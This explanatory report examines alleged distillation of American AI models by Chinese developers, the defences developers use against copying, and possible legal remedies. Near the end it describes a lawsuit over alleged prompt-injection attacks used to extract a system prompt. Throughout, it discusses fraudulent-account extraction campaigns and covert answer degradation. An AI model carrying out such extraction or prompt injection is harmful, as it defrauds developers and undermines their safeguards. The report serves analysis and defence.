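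CNAS relies mainly on what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published about campaigns against their models. It compares the tokens allegedly taken from Claude with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which CNAS puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even if DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had shared the Claude tokens equally, each company's share would be larger than the R1 data "by orders of magnitude".

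This overstates the difference. A third of 150 to 400 billion tokens is 50 to 133 billion, or eight to 21 times the R1 data. The three companies' shares were also very unequal. If exchanges were equally long for all three, MiniMax took roughly 120 to 310 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.4 to 3.6 billion. DeepSeek's share would then be smaller than its own R1 data, even if a lower estimate of 4 billion tokens for that data is correct.

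CNAS also argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run such campaigns unless they were worthwhile. They probably are, but the benefit doesn't have to be large. The answers in MiniMax's campaign would probably have cost less than \$20 million at list prices, so even a modest improvement in its models could justify the expense.

Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. CNAS notes that China has few companies selling expert-written training data, so developers may depend on American models for it. This evidence makes it likely that distillation is common, but it does not show how far Chinese developers would fall behind without it.

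CNAS accepts that it can't measure the effect of copying. For example, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. This might mean that programming skill is easier to copy, but it might equally mean that Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skill that customers pay for. CNAS still considers the evidence strong enough for governments to act on. That is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so people could agree with CNAS about the evidence and disagree about whether to act.

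### Does copying strengthen the case for chip controls?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on a large scale also requires advanced chips. CNAS similarly argues that the controls limit how much copied material Chinese developers can turn into better models, and how many people those models can serve.

The copying step needs relatively few chips. Training a model the size of K3 on 400 billion copied tokens would take about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A thousand accelerators, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, could finish in about a week. The same thousand would need about 18 months to train the base model on 30 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning and serving millions of customers also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's argument therefore applies to a developer's whole programme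 but not to the copying alone.

Copying can undo much of what export controls achieve, but the controls are still worth having. Suppose the leading American developer has 100 units of computing power, and the controls cut a Chinese rival from 20 units to 10. If copied answers make each unit four times as productive, the rival's 10 units are equivalent to 40, more than it had before the controls. Without the controls, copying would have given it the equivalent of 80. The fourfold gain is an assumption, in line with Epoch AI's tentative guess of a several-fold saving, and it would probably shrink as the rival got closer to the model it was copying.

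### Did the controls push Chinese developers towards copying?

The chip controls may also give Chinese developers a reason to copy. Reuters' November report, carried by AsiaOne, describes distillation as a way for China to offset the controls. If that is right, tighter controls would make copying more attractive, and the United States would have to protect its models' outputs as well as its chips.

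xAI has plenty of chips and still partly distilled OpenAI's models, according to Elon Musk's testimony, so a chip shortage can't fully explain why developers distill other companies' models. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading developers in 2026, suggests that what they mainly lack is good data. One Chinese team had tried the country's data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. On this view, independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have the greatest need, because companies like Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses.

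That division looks less convincing now than it did when the article appeared. Its author noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large technology companies, but in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found. If the accusation is true, Alibaba's other businesses evidently didn't stop it from taking the data, though it may still have needed the data less than Moonshot did.

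The two shortages are also connected, because a developer with more chips can produce more of its own training data by having its models attempt problems and keeping the successful attempts. Relaxing the chip controls might therefore reduce copying somewhat, but it would also help Chinese developers in every other part of their work.

### What Chinese military researchers did with American models

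Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, compiled some of them, and Sunny Cheung, a fellow there, analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters describes four projects in some detail.

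| Institution | American model | What the researchers made |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | A model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries of software code, to run inside military networks |
| North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Training examples for a classifier that monitors and moderates social media |
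| The PLA's National University of Defense Technology | None named | A smaller image-processing model for drones |
| Academy of Military Sciences | None named | A target-recognition model for tactical hardware, which researchers tried in simulated naval operations |

Only the first two projects clearly used an American model as the teacher. In the other two, the researchers may have shrunk a model of their own, which is an ordinary use of distillation.

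The named models were also weak by 2026 standards. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, released in 2024. Anyone can now download much better open-weight models. Cheung says Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyberwarfare and tactical decisions. Code summaries and examples for a social media classifier aren't good evidence of that claim, so the evidence for it must come from other papers in the collection.

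The four projects also do not show that the PLA has put into service a system trained on the outputs of American models. They are research, and one of the trials was a simulation. But armed forces seldom publish details of what they deploy, so such a system would probably not appear in academic papers even if it existed.

The Unit 96941 project shows why a military would want a copy. Its researchers considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. A model that runs on the military's own network avoids that problem, and no American company can see what it does or switch it off. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that also carries the Reuters report, quotes Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien. He describes the result as selected abilities in a cheaper, locally controlled system, but he doesn't think it makes China independent of frontier models.

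Chinese military researchers also worry about others copying their models. In January, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to conceal the information in a model's outputs that others could use to reconstruct its abilities.

The PLA can also use commercial Chinese models. CNAS cites a report that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, worked with a Chinese company on a system built on DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's models learned from American ones, the PLA gets some of the benefit of distillation without distilling anything itself. But the PLA could download an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so stopping distillation wouldn't cut it off from American AI.

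### The Chinese government's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusation about Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In CSET's translation, the ministry said the American accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard. It pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. Moonshot also denied the accusation in late July, saying K3 came from its own innovations.

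The ministry responded again on 9 September, the day after the joint US advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

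The ministry is right that distillation is common and that developers outside China learn from Chinese models. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, openly used K3 and a DeepSeek model as teachers. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights for others to download, while the American accusations concern fraudulent accounts and companies that evaded access bans. The ministry doesn't address those methods in these two statements.

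The charge of a double standard is stronger against CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation, which covers only extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under an adversary's control. The definition would not cover an American company that used fake accounts to copy a rival's model.

CSET observes that in July the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but because the ministry emphasizes that distillation is normal practice, it is unclear whether it denies that the companies distilled American models or only that doing so was wrong.

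The two governments had already discussed the subject in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Without agreement on which conduct counts as theft, China's stated openness obliges it to do little.

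### How far behind are Chinese models?

The size of the American lead matters because it limits how much copying can have achieved. Estimates differ widely.

| Source | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to December 2025 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About eight months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI interprets its figures | The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose | About two months |
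| China Daily, October 2026 | The best models of each country | About 3% in performance |

DeepSeek's figures and the US government's differ because they come from different tests. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were

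$$3^{460/200} \approx 12.5$$

times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) calls the 3% gap the lowest on record, but such a figure depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of three percentage points on graduate-level science questions and three maths contests, but by an average of 35 points on tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and translating code between programming languages.

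All these measurements except China Daily's predate Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking by the evaluator Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, concluded that China had caught up. Axios more cautiously suggested that the six-to-12-month lead American policymakers had relied on might have collapsed.

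K3 was still well behind in hacking, so the lead probably became very short in some kinds of work but stayed at several months in others. It may now be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

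### Is it enough to follow closely?

A developer that depends on copying has to wait for someone else to build a better model. Interconnected suggests that letting some distillation continue might help keep a competitor behind, because a distilled student model can't surpass its teacher. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers similarly warned their own side that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

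The limit applies only to copying by itself. A student model that then learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning can overtake its teacher, and Interconnected concedes that capable engineers may achieve this whether or not distillation continues. It expects that ending distillation would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, because China could build a data industry fairly easily.

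For many purposes, a follower doesn't need to overtake the leader. A drone needs a small model that works without a connection, and a government can monitor social media with an old one. Many paying customers also accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones on the marketplace OpenRouter for 19 weeks in a row up to early September. Copying can explain at most part of this popularity, because the most-used model in the last of those weeks came from Tencent, which isn't among the six companies that the US agencies accuse.

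A lead of a few months matters more in hacking, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws, but a follower can still do harm. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The lead would also matter more if AI began to speed up its own development, which is one of CNAS's main worries. If the leader is $L$ months ahead and some measure of ability doubles every $D$ months, the leader's ability is $2^{L/D}$ times the follower's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is twice as capable. If AI research assistants cut the doubling time to three months for both sides, the same lead would make it four times as capable. But copying would also become more valuable, because each new American model would give the follower more to learn from.

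### What a short lead could mean for safety

The shorter a developer's lead, the larger the share of it that a delay for safety testing uses up. An extra month of testing takes an eighth of an eight-month lead but half of a two-month lead. Managers who believe a rival is about to release something similar may therefore cut testing short, and governments may hesitate to require more.

Copying also gives a developer a reason to keep a model in-house so that others can't copy it. That would leave more time to test the model. But outside researchers would have less opportunity to find its faults, and the developer might use it internally before anyone else had examined it.

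There is little direct evidence that a shrinking lead has reduced testing so far. In the closest example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI before release, according to a Financial Times report that Chen and Li cite. People inside the British government reportedly feared that AI companies were going along with American protectionism, not that Anthropic was in a hurry. If so, the rivalry may affect testing through mistrust between governments, including allies, as well as through lack of time.

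The United States and China have nevertheless kept talking about safety. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security, and identifies mistrust and competition as obstacles. Such a system would require each government to reveal failures in models it is trying to keep the other from copying.

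## Can developers detect copying or make it useless?

Developers can make copying slower and more expensive, but no published defence makes a model's answers useless to a determined copier. Anthropic says its newest methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but researchers who tested published methods have often found much weaker effects. Developers can also test whether a finished model learned from theirs, but some of these tests give false positives.

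### Checking who the customer is

Someone who wants to copy a model first needs an account. Developers can ask for a payment card, a phone number or company documents, and can turn away customers from countries they don't serve. These checks take up honest customers' time, reduce their privacy somewhat, and may shut out people who lack the required documents. No developer appears to have published how many would-be copiers its checks stop.

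The campaigns Anthropic described in February suggest that identity checks are a weak barrier by themselves. About 24,000 fraudulent accounts sent 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each, which is as many as a busy honest customer might send. Stricter checks could still raise the copier's costs. If they raised the cost of a working account from \$10 to \$100, the 24,000 accounts would cost \$2.4 million instead of \$240,000. The answers would cost about \$2 million at 5,000 tokens each and \$25 per million tokens, so the copier's total bill would roughly double.

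### Spotting coordinated traffic

Once the copier starts asking questions, the developer can look for suspicious patterns within and across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, subscriptions with far more use than is normal for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because a copier who spreads requests over several services may look harmless to each one. Some honest customers fit these patterns too, such as a start-up that launches a popular product or a university group that tests models on thousands of similar questions.

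Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten defences under the same conditions. Three were detectors that compared batches of 50 questions with ordinary traffic. Two of the detectors flagged every batch when a copier generated questions from templates and follow-ups, but none of the three flagged more than 5% of batches when the copier drew questions from a fixed collection made up mostly of real chatbot requests.

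The third detector missed every batch of generated questions and wrongly flagged one of the four honest batches. The other two flagged no honest batches, but four batches are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of all honest batches would still flag none of four about 6% of the time.

These detectors use only the text of the questions. A developer can also use payment details, network addresses and timing, as Anthropic did when it identified who was behind the copying campaigns, so it may detect copying much better than they do. That could explain part of the 90 to 99% reduction. But Anthropic measured its own defences, and its figure can't include copying that it failed to notice.

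### Hiding the reasoning

Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI does this for its o-series models and Anthropic for Claude 4, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Many providers have also stopped returning the token probabilities that helped copiers recover part of a model's weights.

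Withholding reasoning traces or token probabilities also hurts honest customers. Someone who sees only a summary can't check every step for mistakes, and a programmer without token probabilities has a harder time measuring the model's confidence. Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learn something from summaries. A developer that hides traces also still has to give detailed explanations to customers who ask for them.

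### Making answers harder to learn from

A developer can go further and change the answers so that they help a reader but not a student model trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model rewrites each reasoning trace before the customer sees it. The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter, trained small student models on the rewritten traces, and kept the instructions that reduced the students' performance most.

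The best rewriting instructions cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left it below 20% on two sets of maths problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A frontier developer probably wouldn't get the same improvement, because the rewriter had about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, and a frontier developer has no model 17 times the size of its best one. Running a second model on every answer would also add cost and delay.

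Liu and colleagues tested trace rewriting on larger models, along with two other defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the teacher towards words that should make a student worse, and DOGe retrains the teacher's final layer for the same purpose. The copier trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 1,000 answers from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, using one of three methods. The table shows how much each defence changed the student's average accuracy on six tests, in percentage points.

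| Defence | Direct imitation | Generated follow-up questions | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The largest effect was 3.5 points, and some students did slightly better with the defence than without it. But the experiment may understate the defences' effect, because most of the copied answers were replies to general requests instead of long solutions to maths problems. The students may also have learned little from those answers, leaving little for a defence to remove. In a related test with Llama models, a student that imitated the teacher directly averaged 60.7% after training on 100 answers and 60.5% after 10,000. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these defences don't work in every setting, but weak evidence about how they would affect someone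 who copies a model by collecting millions of reasoning traces.

### What counts as defeating a defence?

Whether a defence works depends on what the copier can do. Libon and colleagues propose that researchers state how many requests the copier can send, how many different questions the copier has, and which features the API offers. Most earlier studies assumed that the copier asks each question once and trains on the answers exactly as they arrive.

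Under those assumptions, ADS reduced a student's accuracy on school maths problems by about 40%, while the teacher's own accuracy fell by about 20%. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with 5,231 problems and found that a copier could remove much of the protection with some simple processing of the answers. The student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three mildest of five settings when the copier made at least twice as many requests as there were questions, and at all five with one additional API feature and enough requests.

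It's reasonable to assume that a copier can send extra requests, because a defence that damages answers makes honest customers send more too. If 70% of answers are right and attempts are independent, a customer needs an average of

$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.4$$

requests to get a correct one. A copier on the same service can try again just as easily.

Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence could be worse than none if companies and governments rely on it and stop looking for better ones. Their results cover only one defence and small models, so other methods may not fail in the same way. But the results show that readers can learn little from a single percentage without knowing the assumptions behind it.

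### A defence that leaves single-account customers alone

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes LADS, a defense against copying that doesn't degrade the answers. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, and LADS controls where those numbers come from. Each account still gets answers as varied and as good as before. But when different accounts ask similar questions, the service reuses the same random numbers, so the answers tend to resemble each other. A copier with hundreds of accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates.

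In the simplest version, which ignores what the questions are about, $K$ accounts that each send $T$ requests would normally collect $KT$ independent answers. Under the defence they collect only $T$. The limit on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}.$$

This limit is about seven times as large with 50 accounts. In the full version, the loss depends on how many groups of similar questions the copier asks about.

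Diao and colleagues tested the full version with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. The copier asked ten versions of each question, and similar questions shared random numbers 70% of the time. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Test and student | Before copying | After copying, no defence | After copying, with LADS | Share of the gain that the copier kept |
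|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copier still kept more than half of the gain in every case. Asking ten versions of each question also favours the defence, and Diao and colleagues expect a weaker effect on a copier whose questions cover many subjects. The method would mainly harm honest people who use several accounts, such as researchers running a large evaluation, because they would get less varied answers without knowing why. Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access without the shared randomness. Even a modest effect could make the method worthwhile, since ordinary customers lose almost nothing, but nobody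 has yet reported testing it against a copier who adapts to it.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

In their September advisory, the US agencies told American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), this advice covers requests that developers confidently identify as malicious, and the agencies don't want developers to tell users about the changes.

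A banned copier knows to move to another account, but secretly spoiled answers could ruin a training run before the copier notices. This advantage may not last, because the agencies also say that Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

Some secret measures are already in use. Libon and colleagues describe leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which showed that the company's service silently added descriptions of fake tools to the text its model received. Fake tools might contaminate a copier's training data without making an honest customer's answers wrong, so they are much less risky than altering the answers.

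How often honest customers would get altered answers depends mainly on the detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 of a developer's million customers are distillers and that the detector catches all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 1,000 honest customers, and distillers would make up only 9% of the customers who get altered answers. At 0.001%, it would flag about ten honest customers, and the distillers' share would rise to 91%. To show that the rate is that low, a developer would need to check roughly 300,000 honest customers with no false alarms.

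Customers wrongly suspected of copying might put faulty code from an altered answer into a product, or rely on a bad summary of a medical study. If the changes are subtle, these customers may never notice, and the developer may never learn of its mistake. If they were blocked instead, they could complain or go elsewhere, and the developer could use their complaints to find its detector's errors. Altered answers could also reach a proxy reseller's ordinary customers, who have broken the access rules but aren't training a rival model.

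Secretly giving wrong answers is therefore hard to justify unless the developer has strong evidence about who is behind an account, and with that evidence it could usually ban the account instead. Removing detail from the reasoning while keeping the final answer correct does much less harm. A developer that alters answers could at least say so publicly and let customers ask for a review, though some copiers would learn from a review that they had been noticed.

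### How a text watermark works

If these defences fail, a developer can still look for traces of its own text in the finished copy. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. In one simple design, the key and the preceding words determine which words in the vocabulary are favoured, and the model chooses those words slightly more often. The favoured set changes with each word, so readers don't see the same words over and over.

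To test a text of $T$ words, the developer counts the favoured words, $g$. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is favoured, a text without the watermark should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. The test measures how far the count is above that number, in units of its normal random variation:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With 1,000 words, $\gamma = 0.5$ and 560 favoured words, the excess is 60 and the normal variation is 15.8, so $z$ is about 3.8. If each word is like an independent coin toss, a text without the watermark would score that high about once in 13,000 tries. With the same 56% share in 100 words, $z$ is 1.2, and a text without the watermark would score that high more than one time in ten.

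Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't favor particular words. It chooses between equally good words using a random number derived from the key and the last few words, and someone with the key can later check whether the choices match. Anthropic found no effect on the quality of Claude's text. The watermark is weak in short or factual passages and in most computer code, where few words are interchangeable. The weakness in code matters because coding is allegedly one of the skills distillers wanted most.

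Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, not to catch distillers, and the watermark doesn't identify a user or a conversation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude tidies it up. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect, but a translation by Claude carries the full watermark.

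### Finding the watermark in a student model

A watermark in a text shows that the teacher probably helped to write it. To show that a student model was trained on such text, the developer has to find the same pattern in the student's own output. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced this idea and called text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it. It found that training on text without a watermark was difficult to detect in the most realistic conditions.

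*TextSeal* (2026) describes a test for a student model whose weights are available. The developer shows the student the beginning of a watermarked answer, records the word it predicts as most likely to come next, and repeats this at every position. A student trained on watermarked text should predict the words the watermark favours slightly too often. The developer has to leave out words that the student could have copied from the text it was shown, because those don't show what it learned in training. The watermark didn't make the answers less useful for training, so it can help identify a copy but not prevent one.

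The developer also needs to know how a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text would score. *Watermark Basins* (2026) estimates this using public models not trained on that text and decoy keys that nobody used to mark anything. Such a model would have a one in 1,000 chance of fitting the real key better than each of 999 decoys.

Reports conflict on how well watermarks survive copying. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a signal as strong as the one detected had a probability below $10^{-30}$ of arising by chance. Liu and colleagues found almost no useful signal with three watermarking methods, although they trained each student model on only 1,000 answers. Rewording the answers before training weakened one of the signals further but also made the student models perform worse.

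Ma and colleagues had more success by planting a fact instead of a pattern. They hid an arbitrary association between two terms in 10% of the teacher's traces, then asked students about it. With 20 questions, they detected at least 99% of the copies and raised false alarms in at most 2% of trials. An older method based on synonyms raised false alarms in 76% to 100% of trials. But the trials for each type of student repeated the test on the same uncopied model, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag the many different models on the market.

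Even a copier who never trains on a teacher model's text may leave evidence. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a watermark in the scores a teacher model gives a student model's answers. The watermark appeared in how the student formatted its answers and solved problems. It remained detectable after further training, though deliberate removal attempts weakened it.

### False accusations

A watermark test can appear to detect a watermark with near certainty when there is none. Liu and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's unwatermarked answers, and the test still gave a probability of only about $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, or one in 38 million, that the signal was due to chance. A student trained the same way on watermarked answers got almost exactly the same result, so the watermark had contributed nothing. The unmarked student had copied the teacher, but the same error could affect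 a model that hadn't. One possible cause is that the test treats words as independent when a model's habits link them. The researchers could see the error only because they had an unmarked student for comparison.

Tests that work without a watermark can be even less reliable. DuFFin, another method in the benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions to measure how often a suspect model agrees with the supposed teacher. Liu and colleagues compared each of three copies with each of four models that hadn't been copied from the teacher. The copy looked more like the teacher in only two of the 12 pairs, fewer than the six expected by chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same developer and model family as the teacher, scored highest. Agreement can come from a shared developer or similar training data as well as from copying.

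Even a perfect watermark test that correctly detected Claude's text in a model's training data couldn't show who had collected the text or whether they had broken any rules, because a developer could train on Claude's words from the public web without ever opening an account. The same applies when a model's output identifies it as Claude.

These limits matter for a claim by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke in July 2026 of watermarks in Chinese models. That month he said the administration would investigate whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones, according to *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article dismisses the accusations as groundless. Bessent repeated the accusation of distillation at a House hearing in September, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson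 said it politicised normal technical and commercial practice, according to 凤凰网's *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026).

If Bessent meant a watermark in the technical sense, it probably didn't come from Claude. Anthropic announced its text watermark, for future models, in August, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Gemini is a more plausible source. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, and the US agencies list Gemini models among those that Moonshot allegedly used. An American developer could also have used a watermark without announcing it. Or Bessent may have used the word loosely, to mean a similar writing style or models that call themselves Claude.

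No public test appears to support the claim. K3's weights can be downloaded and Google has the key to its own watermark, so Google could check whether K3 was trained on marked Gemini text. To be convincing, Google would have to publish the results of the same check with decoy keys and on models not trained on that text.

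## What can courts and governments do about it?

US law gives developers strong claims against people who steal model weights, and weaker ones against people who train other models on the answers of the developers' models, which is called distillation. No frontier developer appears to have sued over distillation, so the main legal questions about it are still open. The US government has threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have imposed any for it.

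A developer can bring four main kinds of claim in a US court, while only the government can impose export controls and sanctions.

| Legal route | What someone must show | Against a thief of weights | Against a distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The copier agreed to terms, broke them and caused a loss | Works if the thief had agreed to terms, as an employee or licensed user would have | Works against the account holder, but not against someone who got the answers second-hand |
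| Trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and the copier got it improperly | Strong | Uncertain, because the developer gives its answers to customers |
| Copyright | The developer owns a protected work, and the copying wasn't fair use | Unsettled for the weights, stronger for the software around them | Weak, because the developer probably doesn't own the answers |
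| Computer misuse | The copier entered a computer without permission and, in most civil suits, caused at least \$5,000 of loss | Strong if the thief broke in | Depends on how the copier got the accounts |
| Export controls and sanctions | For the best-known blacklist, reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy | Available | Available |

### Contract

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim against a distiller, because leading developers' terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. But the developer has to show who was behind each account, which is hard when the customer registered under a false name. It also has to show how much money it lost.

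A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a proxy reseller stored Claude's answers and sold them to a company that had never opened an account, Anthropic could sue the reseller for breach but probably not the company. The hobbyists who downloaded Mistral's leaked model had signed nothing, so Mistral probably couldn't have sued them for breach either.

Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which collects data from websites, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts it didn't own. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers that the developer doesn't own.

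### Trade secrets and stolen files

Trade-secret law suits model weights well, because developers guard them closely and the weights would lose much of their value if rivals had them. The nearest example is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, although Ding took documents about chips and data-centre software rather than weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage for stealing thousands of pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

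Economic espionage is a more serious charge than trade-secret theft and requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding had founded an AI company in China and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but Business Today (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence didn't establish that intent or knowledge. The judge threw out the espionage convictions but left the seven for trade-secret theft in place.

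On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and about \$189,000 in restitution. The law allows up to ten years for each count of trade-secret theft. Ding must also pay a fine, but Business Today reports it as \$25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as \$2,500. These penalties would be small compared with the value of model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though another case could bring a longer sentence.

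Winning a lawsuit against a company that benefits from a theft is harder than convicting the thief. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take xAI's secrets. A developer might face a similar problem if a rival got its model's answers through a reseller, since the developer would need evidence that the rival directed the reseller or knew how the reseller got them.

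### Are a model's answers secret?

Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, or figuring out how a product works by examining it. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, brought the closest AI cases. In February 2025 it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, over its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation begins.

OpenEvidence (2025) alleged that Pathway had made dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, using inputs written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and had used what it learned to build a "copycat" service. It also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Pathway replied that it had seen only public information and that questioning a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering,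 according to JD Supra. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret.

The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether information can still be a trade secret if anyone can get it from the model with the right prompt. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes a comparison that helps developers. A software company can sell a program to the public and still keep its source code as a trade secret, because buyers receive only the compiled version.

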